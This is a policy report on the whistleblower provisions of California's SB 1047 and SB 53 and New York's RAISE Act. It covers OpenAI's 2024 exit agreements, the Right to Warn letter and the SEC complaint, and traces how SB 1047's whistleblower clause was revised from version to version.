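# Former AI lab employees and the whistleblower clauses of California's and New York's AI safety laws

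## The three bills and the gap in whistleblower law

Between 2024 and 2026, a few former employees of OpenAI and other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, asked California and New York to protect insiders who report dangerous conduct. They also wanted the companies to publish how they manage the risks of their models. Part of what they asked for became law. California now protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing such dangers. New York will also require such a plan from 2027, but its lawmakers removed a section on employee protections from the bill before passing it.

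| Bill | Sponsor in the legislature | Fate | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Senator Scott Wiener | Introduced February 2024; passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California) | Senator Scott Wiener | Introduced January 2025; passed 13 September 2025; signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
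| RAISE Act, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (New York) | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

All three bills passed their legislatures without much trouble, but getting the governors' approval was harder. SB 1047 passed the California Assembly 48 to 16 and its final Senate vote 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the last vote on SB 53 as 29 to 8, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025) records that the New York Senate passed the RAISE Act 58 to 1.

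SB 1047 was the most demanding of the three. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and its June 2024 version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the passages of his veto message that appear in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill looked only at the largest models and ignored how people use them, but he did not object to protecting employees. Wiener returned the next year with a much smaller bill, SB 53. The April 2025 version protected whistleblowers and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely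 opposition to this version, which did not yet include the duties to publish that were added later.

### How a bill changes on the way

The California legislature reprints a bill each time a committee or a full chamber amends it, and the new text replaces the old. Committee staff analyze the version current at the time. A statement about SB 53 may therefore be true of one version but not another. In the April 2025 version, a reportable risk had to threaten death or serious injury to more than 100 people (or a billion dollars in damage). In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the threshold for deaths or serious injuries is more than 50 people.

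The Senate voted twice on SB 1047 because when the second chamber changes a bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step known as concurrence. On 15 August 2024, in response to industry advice, Wiener removed a proposed state office for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, and the Senate had to approve the amended bill.

SB 53's passage was more hurried. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill in July, but the Assembly later rewrote much of it on the floor, so it went back to the committee on 11 September 2025. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes per witness, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Senate concurred two days later. People outside the negotiations had little time to read the important changes in wording. San Francisco Public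 Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces a narrowing of the protections to bargaining with industry in those final weeks.

New York bills also go through successive versions, and a letter after the bill number marks each reprint (the RAISE Act passed as S6953B and A6453B). A governor who wants changes to a bill that has already passed can negotiate them with the sponsor and the legislative leaders, then sign the original bill, which becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. The legislature then passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, containing the agreed changes.

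The changes can be trivial or can replace most of the law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's statute or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her signing memorandum, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she faulted the bill for broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Bores and Hochul agreed on a text that takes much of its language from California's law but keeps some of New York's terms, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New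 York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An ordinary amendment had removed the employee section months before this bargain.

### The people and the sponsors

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit OpenAI in 2024. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblowing organisation AIWI, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. In June 2024, he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, signed Right to Warn, an open letter in which current and former employees asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, stayed at OpenAI until October 2024 and is not among the letter's named signers.

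Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both California bills. In New York, Bores carried the RAISE Act in the Assembly and Gounardes in the Senate. When Bores introduced it, he listed four requirements for AI companies, including that they not fire employees who flag risks.

New York and California use the word "sponsor" differently. In New York, a sponsor is a legislator. In California, the legislator is called the bill's author, and its sponsors are outside organisations that help to develop and promote it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a nonprofit that brings young people into campaigns against AI harms. Encode Justice later shortened its name to Encode, and it sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action and a policy group called the Secure AI Project. Kokotajlo, Saunders and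 Brundage were not sponsors in either sense. They could support a bill with their experience and their names, but other people decided what went into it.

### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, or for none. A whistleblower law makes an exception by barring the employer from punishing someone for passing on certain information, on the theory that the public's need for the information outweighs the employer's need for discretion.

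*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), divides whistleblower laws into four parts: who is protected, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what remedy they have if the employer retaliates. An employee needs all four. For example, a law that covers only reports to the government does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist, even if the information is of a kind the law covers.

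California already had a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which is strong by most standards. Most of the people who build frontier models work in California, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* ranks the statute as their most important existing protection.

The law covers employees in every industry, public and private. According to the text on FindLaw, it also protects people whom the employer suspects of reporting something, employees whose relatives did the reporting, and anyone who refuses to take part in breaking the law. It does not cover independent contractors, which is a significant gap in this industry because, as LawAI points out, AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses).

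The employee may go to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The employee may also testify to a public body conducting an inquiry. The press is not on the list. The state attorney general runs a hotline for whistleblowers.

An employee who has suffered retaliation can sue, and a court can make the employer pay her legal fees. The employer may also have to pay her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. That is one fifty-thousandth of $500 million, the annual revenue at which SB 53 classes a developer as large. LawAI calls the penalty meagre, which seems fair, although a lawsuit for damages could cost an employer far more. A neighbouring section shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove that it would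 have dismissed her anyway.

Section 1102.5 protects an employee's report only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. If she had such cause, she keeps her protection even if an investigation later clears the company.

### Dangerous but legal

Suppose a company releases a new model without testing whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The state has no AI safety rule, so nothing obliges the company to test. An engineer tells the attorney general's office what happened, and the company fires her. She is an employee and she went to a proper recipient, but her retaliation claim still fails, however dangerous the model is, because she cannot point to any law she had reason to think the company had broken.

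Kokotajlo alleges a similar breach during his own time at OpenAI. *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) reports his claim that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believes that SB 1047 would either have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The alleged breach was of company procedure, which is neither a statute nor a regulation.

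Even if very reckless conduct usually breaks some law, an employee who reports it before it causes harm may have no legal protection. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes an imaginary company that tests its model and learns that it can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model anyway with flimsy safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold grant that after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might find a workable charge, since some American criminal laws are very broad. But they doubt that an employee fired for reporting the results before the disaster would have any recourse.

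Judge-made law may also protect her. Courts in many states will not let an employer fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy, and safety often qualifies. But LawAI notes that even lawyers find it difficult to predict how a court will apply that rule. The gap is therefore mostly one of uncertainty, since nobody can tell an employee in advance whether she is protected. I suspect most people would see that as a reason to keep quiet.

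The gap matters more in AI than elsewhere because so few regulations apply to AI. The coalition behind SB 53 told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that in an established industry a safety hazard probably violates some regulation, so reporting the hazard also means reporting a violation. Other legislatures had already protected reports of dangers whether or not they broke a law. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, and Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, also covers such dangers.

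AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) cites figures from other industries, where whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures are encouraging, but they may not show how much a wider law would bring to light at AI labs. Fraud is already illegal, and an employee who sees it has a fair idea of what she is seeing. Competent colleagues may disagree about how likely an untested model is to cause harm.

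A legislature can close the gap in two ways, and SB 53 uses both. A legislature can add dangers to the list of things an employee may report, or it can impose new duties on companies, so that dangerous conduct that used to be legal becomes a violation that section 1102.5 already covers. If the law requires a developer to publish and follow a safety plan, an employee who sees the company ignore the plan has a violation to report. The former employees' request for publication therefore supports their request for protection.

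Widening the list carries risks. A law that protected every disclosure about a frontier model would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one of its engineers, and it might spread dangerous technical details. LawAI takes these risks seriously. They are a good reason to limit who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit reports to violations of law, since officials can keep a report confidential whether or not the danger it describes is illegal.

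Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore lose her job and also be sued for disclosing the company's secrets.

Her contract may forbid the report as well. The SB 53 coalition told the committee that AI companies' confidentiality agreements often restrict "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law", so they can cover disclosures the statute leaves out. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. At OpenAI, departing employees also stood to lose equity they had already earned.

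## Exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract called a general release. Kelsey Piper of Vox saw a copy, and Simon Willison quotes her report on its terms. The contract forbade employees to reveal that it existed or to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

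Companies sometimes pay departing staff to stay silent, usually with extra severance. OpenAI instead let departing employees who signed its exit agreement keep the vested equity they already had, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI employees' original contracts gave them 60 days to sign the release, but some exit papers gave them only seven, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the documents Vox published. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI discouraged people from consulting a lawyer, though it extended the deadline when they insisted. A corporate lawyer who contacted him to defend most of the arrangement as standard practice still thought seven days was unacceptable.

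OpenAI also controlled whether former employees could sell their equity. The equity did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. When employees objected to the threat to cancel their equity, OpenAI warned instead that it could exclude them from future tender offers, which would leave them with valuable equity they could not sell.

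The secrecy term kept all this hidden, since nobody who had signed could warn departing colleagues. It could also outlast the rest of the contract. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, later received an email releasing him from his promise not to criticise the company. He then noticed that he might still be barred from admitting he had ever made the promise, and he asked the company's permission before mentioning it.

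Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and refused to sign. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *OpenAI #8* (2024), he says he expected to lose his equity after 60 days and told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical. He told Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose article the NZ Herald republished, that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, which is a little less than AIWI's figure. In a reply to a forum post by simeon_c, he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

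OpenAI restored his equity after the press reports. Although he had refused to sign, the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined the company still limited what he could say.

### What OpenAI changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that Altman had not known, since his signature is on the incorporation documents that gave the company the power to take equity back. Altman may have signed them without reading every clause, but OpenAI says it noticed the problem in February, and Mowshowitz points to exit papers with similar terms from as late as 29 April.

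On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. AIWI reports that Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

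It is unclear how firmly the emails bound OpenAI. In some, the company told recipients that it was releasing them from their agreements. In others, including one that Saunders quoted, it said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and it could later change its mind. Beth Barnes, another former employee, noted that her agreement allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so she could not tell what legal force an email had.

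OpenAI also did not promise equal access to tender offers in its message. In at least two earlier sales, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI said it did not expect to change its practice of offering everyone the same price. Mowshowitz fairly describes this statement as less than a promise.

### The complaint to the SEC

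In July 2024, the dispute reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The lawyer Stephen Kohn had filed a complaint for "one or more employees or former employees" (Kohn 2024, *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*). His clients remained anonymous, so nobody outside the case can tell whether any of them signed Right to Warn.

The SEC has a rule against hindering anyone from telling it about possible violations of securities law. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four ways in which OpenAI's contracts allegedly broke the law:

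- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

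The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement and fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to tell all its past and present employees about their right to report and to correct what they called its culture of secrecy.

OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy already protected the right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Whistleblower Network News's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers From OpenAI* reports that a spokesperson, Hannah Wong, also said the company had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This was true, but it answered only part of the complaint. A company can still owe a penalty for a clause it has stopped using, and the requirement to ask for consent was a separate issue.

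OpenAI gave a group of senators a fuller answer on 31 July, which Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan summarise in their letter to Altman of 8 August 2024. The company said it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees and had run an anonymous "Integrity Line" since March. It also said its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if the two conflicted. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked in a separate letter how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

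The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint, according to AIWI. The rule concerns securities law, so even a complete victory would have done little for an engineer who reported an untested model, unless she could show that OpenAI had deceived its investors about the testing.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

Right to Warn was published a few weeks before the complaint became public, and its signatories wanted broader changes. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. Former employees Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while two other former employees and four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI researchers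 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Nanda was the only person to sign the letter under his own name while still working at one of the companies whose practices it criticised. He said he had no particular concern to report about his current or former employers. He signed because he thought any company trying to build human-level AI should have to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

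Right to Warn argues that AI companies have private information about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are, but only weak obligations to share any of it with governments and none to share it with the public. Current and former employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws do not help enough, because many of the risks of AI are not yet regulated.

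Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for dangerous capabilities. He thought it thorough, but worried that commercial pressure might leave staff too little time to carry it out. An employee who found that the company had broken this voluntary commitment could report it only to the company.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles.

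| Principle | Can a company adopt it alone? |
|---|---|
| 1. No agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and no retaliation against critics through their vested equity | Yes. OpenAI had promised most of this in May |
| 2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Partly. A company can set up the channel, but it takes a law to give a regulator the power and the duty to act |
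| 3. A culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may also raise concerns with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets | Yes, though an employee would need a law or a contract to enforce it |
| 4. No retaliation against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | In theory. A dependable version needs a statute |

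OpenAI later adopted protections of its own. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern proves unfounded. The current version, which OpenAI (2026) announced in January, covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm its customers or society. This includes dangers that break no law, so on paper the policy is broader than section 1102.5.

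But an employee may not be able to enforce a company's internal policy. As AIWI points out, such a policy creates no legal rights unless it explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not take them away. An engineer who loses her job despite the policy may have no claim to take to court. So even the principles that a company could adopt on its own seem to protect employees better when a statute backs them.

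### How much should an employee be free to publish?

The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that whistleblower protections should exist, but thought this one would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they liked. Confidential information from an AI lab can be dangerous in itself. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to go public.

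Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her colleagues had brought her into launch discussions even though they knew she might delay a launch. Her experience is encouraging, but it concerns objections she raised inside the company. Achiam was mainly worried about people who take confidential information outside their company.

A better reply is that the signatories accepted, in the principle itself, that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process wherever one exists. They kept the freedom to go straight to the public only until there was such a process. Mowshowitz reports that Saunders and Ziegler said the aim was to get companies to create a process that people would use. A company that disliked public disclosures could avoid most of them by creating such a process.

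Mowshowitz rejected the charge of carte blanche but still thought the principle went too far. He has a point, because the letter does not define an "adequate" process or specify who decides that one has failed, so in practice the employee would decide. A legislature, unlike a company, can avoid much of this difficulty by naming an official who may receive the information in confidence.

Directing every employee to the company's own board is not enough either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he received an official warning for sharing a memo about weak security with the board. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information. The public has mostly heard his side, but an employee who knew of the case might well prefer to contact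 a regulator.

### Contracts or dangers

Other critics thought the letter had the wrong subject. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had expected to read about bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI. The letter names these dangers but is mostly about agreements and reporting. In *The Open Letter*, Hammond called it "baffling" that the former employees were worried about a piece of paper, and urged them to speak up and accept the consequences.

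The journalist Casey Newton had a similar complaint. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific allegation to the New York Times, about Microsoft's tests in India, and that Microsoft denied it. But Newton also suggested that the signatories' agreements with OpenAI might forbid them to say more.

This reply still holds after OpenAI's changes in May, because those changes dealt with disparagement and left confidentiality largely alone. Barnes explained that a non-disparagement clause matters when someone wants to criticise a company using public information. If the criticism relies on something they saw at work, as the most useful warnings do, their confidentiality agreement already forbids it.

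Hammond's demand for courage is also a little unfair to Kokotajlo, who had been ready to give up most of his family's wealth. Outsiders admittedly cannot tell a person with a terrible secret from a person with nothing to add, since both stay silent. But the one allegation Newton mentions, that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it, later gained support when Microsoft reversed its denial, according to Warren and Trahan.

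### From pledges to laws

The letter's strategy was odd because its signatories did not trust the companies to share information voluntarily, yet asked them for voluntary commitments. One advantage of this approach was speed. OpenAI had rewritten its exit papers within a week of the Vox report, faster than any legislature could have acted. But it had done so under the pressure of bad publicity, which does not last.

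OpenAI's first response to the letter offered little more. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Altman has long argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it early so that the public can find its flaws (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). On that view, insiders' warnings matter less because everyone will soon see the problems. But early release works poorly for a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

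The letter asked for pledges, but when it came out Kokotajlo and his colleagues also told the New York Times that lawmakers should regulate the industry. Kokotajlo called for "democratically accountable, transparent governance". Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had earlier advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge. He argued that employees should be allowed to talk about risks as well as crimes. That same June, California's SB 1047 gained a wider whistleblower clause, and in August Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to Newsom to answer OpenAI's opposition to the bill.

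Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024, twelve days before Newsom's veto. He said he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company by itself to make responsible decisions about human-level AI. He attached the text of Right to Warn to his testimony.

Saunders (2024) said in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that the company had repeatedly prioritized releasing its models over testing them rigorously. This especially worried him because OpenAI's newest system, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and a developer that tested carelessly might miss such an ability.

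These claims come from one former employee, who had left OpenAI seven months earlier. Still, they are the kind that Hammond and Newton had found missing in June, and an outside inspector could check them.

Saunders asked the senators to give employees who blow the whistle a clear point of contact and legal protection. He also wanted outside organisations to test AI models before and after release and to share the results. He supported an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed. Most of this went well beyond the letter's four principles, and the other signatories had not endorsed it.

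The first four demands in the list below come from the letter. The fifth combines Saunders's request for legal protection with the letter's argument about unregulated risks, and the rest come from his testimony.

1. Companies should not use non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risk, or punish critics through their vested equity.
2. Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
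3. Current and former employees should be free to raise concerns about risk in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks when other processes have failed or do not exist.
5. The law should protect employees who report serious dangers, including dangers that break no law.
6. Insiders should have a clear point of contact for their reports.
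7. The law should require AI companies to be transparent.
8. Outside organisations should test models before and after release, and the results should be shared.
9. An independent body should oversee the companies.

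## How SB 1047's whistleblower clause was written

SB 1047 already contained a short whistleblower clause when Senator Wiener introduced it in February 2024, four months before Right to Warn. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of the bill, over which the clause grew. Unlike California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, the final wording would have protected people who reported serious dangers that broke no law.

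| Version | People protected | What they could report | Recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Employees | Breaches of the bill's safety rules | Attorney General | Court order for the employee; state penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost |
| 5 June | Also corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities | As before | Attorney General; an anonymous channel inside the company | Court order; state penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost |
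| 3 July | Also subcontractors who did such work | Also unreasonable risks of critical harm, whether or not they broke a law | Also the Labor Commissioner | As before |
| Final text, passed in late August | As before | As before | As before | Court order; state penalty of up to $10,000 |

### The first drafts

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) protected employees who told the attorney general that their company was breaking the bill's safety rules, if they had reasonable cause to believe it. Developers could not stop employees from making these reports or punish them for doing so. The rules required developers of "covered models", the very large models that the bill regulated, to write and follow a safety plan and test for dangerous abilities, among other things.

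This clause added little to existing law. If SB 1047 had passed in that form, a breach of its safety rules would have violated a state statute, and section 1102.5 already protects employees who report such violations to a government agency. Its main addition was to let the attorney general publish a complaint, or a summary of it, if doing so served the public interest.

The 5 June version of the bill, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), expanded "employee" to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage a model's hazardous capabilities. This addressed one of the two gaps that LawAI finds in section 1102.5, the exclusion of contractors. It did not address the other, the lack of protection for reports of dangers that break no law.

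The 5 June version also required each developer to set up an internal process for anonymous reports. The developer had to tell the employee every month what it was doing about her report, and to share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest. Right to Warn asked companies for a similar anonymous way to report concerns to the board, but the letter came out only a day earlier, on 4 June, so it is very unlikely to have inspired this requirement.

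### What the privacy committee did in June

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June, two weeks after the letter. Its staff had certainly seen the letter, because they opened their analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), by quoting its first paragraphs. (They dated it 2 June and described the signatories as current and former OpenAI employees, which left out the two from Google DeepMind.)

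They used the letter to argue for the bill as a whole, writing that SB 1047 would strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know. They did not quote the letter's argument that ordinary whistleblower laws are too narrow.

The staff listed a stronger whistleblower clause among six matters on which Wiener had agreed to keep working. The entry reads, in full, "Expanding whistleblower protections in collaboration with the Assembly Judiciary Committee." The staff did not explain what was wrong with the existing clause or suggest new wording. The committee's own amendments dealt with other things, such as compulsory outside audits from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) records that the committee passed the amended bill and sent it to the Judiciary Committee.

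The Markup says the clause was added on the committee's recommendation, shortly after the letter. This was also shortly after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit papers and OpenAI decided to disband a safety committee. Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, said she helped add the protections because industry insiders felt muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She thought the protections "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI".

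Bauer-Kahan's explanation fits the Vox report at least as well as it fits the letter. Before the letter's signatories asked for such protection, Google employees had already done so in 2021, after the company fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team.

The record therefore shows that the committee knew about the letter when Wiener promised to widen the clause, but not that he made the promise because of it. The letter probably helped, since the new wording fixed its main legal complaint almost exactly.

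### The July rewrite

The Judiciary Committee's analysis is dated 1 July, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Two days later, the California Legislature printed a new version of the bill, *CA SB1047*, which replaced the old clause with a much longer one. Under it, an employee could report a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The signatories of Right to Warn had complained about the lack of protection for such reports.

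The July clause also let employees report to the Labor Commissioner, the official who enforces the state's employment laws. It applied to the developer and its contractors and subcontractors, so a firm that supplied testers could not stop the testers from reporting either.

Read literally, the July clause protected anything an employee told the two officials, provided she had good reason to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model was dangerous. The information did not have to concern the breach or the danger. Lawmakers corrected this in August by requiring that the information itself indicate a breach or a danger.

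### How the final clause worked

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they helped to assess the risk of critical harm from covered models. It would therefore have covered an outside specialist who tested a developer's newest model and found that it gave precise instructions for shutting down a power grid. Section 1102.5 does not cover her because she is a contractor. Ordinary employees did not have to meet the bill's condition, so an accountant who came across the test results could also have reported them. The clause did not mention former employees, although they had done most of the campaigning.

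The specialist could have reported two kinds of problem. The first was a breach of the bill's safety rules. By August, those rules required a developer to follow its own safety plan, assess a model before releasing it, report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year.

She could also have reported an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which the bill defined as one of the following:

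- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

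A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047's whistleblower clause would have protected reports of dangers from any AI model, even if the developer had followed every rule. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they could still have trained and evaluated one, and the ban did not apply to smaller models. A specialist who found that a model endangered the power grid, for example, could have reported the danger while the company was still testing the model.

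The clause bound only developers of covered models and the firms that worked for them, so it did not protect employees of a company that had never trained a model large enough to be covered, however dangerous its smaller models were.

#### Reports, contracts and publicity

The clause protected the specialist only if she went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. It did not protect her if she went to a journalist, even after trying everything else. Right to Warn's fourth principle would have protected her in that case.

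The two officials could publish her complaint or send it to the governor if they thought this would serve the public interest. Before publishing it, they had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger public safety. Letting officials decide what the public learned addresses much of Joshua Achiam's worry about carte blanche, but it also means they might decide to do nothing.

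The clause would have barred a developer from using terms of employment, including secrecy agreements, to prevent a report to either official. Even trying to enforce such terms would have broken the law. An employee would no longer have had to risk a lawsuit to find out whether her confidentiality agreement allowed the report. But the clause would not have stopped a company from asking departing staff to promise not to criticise it in public, the promise that had caused the scandal at OpenAI.

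#### Notices and the internal channel

Developers had to inform everyone working on covered models of these rights. They could either display a notice in every workplace, so long as new and remote staff received an equivalent one, or send all employees a written notice at least once a year and make sure each of them acknowledged it.

The anonymous internal channel covered more than it had in June. Employees could use it to report a breach of any law, misleading statements about the company's safety plan, or a failure to disclose known risks. They needed only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than reasonable cause. The developer had to keep the reports and its responses for seven years and share them each quarter with officers and directors whom the reports did not implicate.

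The internal channel offered weaker protection because the clause expressly forbade retaliation only for reports to the two officials. Section 1102.5 would have protected an employee who told her manager about a violation of law. But an employee who used the internal channel to report a known risk that the company had lawfully kept quiet would have had to rely mostly on her anonymity, and in a small team, colleagues can often guess who wrote a report.

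#### What happened if the company retaliated

An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, such as an order reinstating her while the dispute continued. The attorney general could sue the developer for damages, penalties and legal fees, but the clause did not expressly let the employee sue for damages herself. If she had reported a violation of law, she could sue for them under section 1102.5. If she had reported a danger that broke no law, she would have needed the attorney general's help or a judge willing to find that her dismissal violated public policy.

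### Anthropic's conditions and the August amendments

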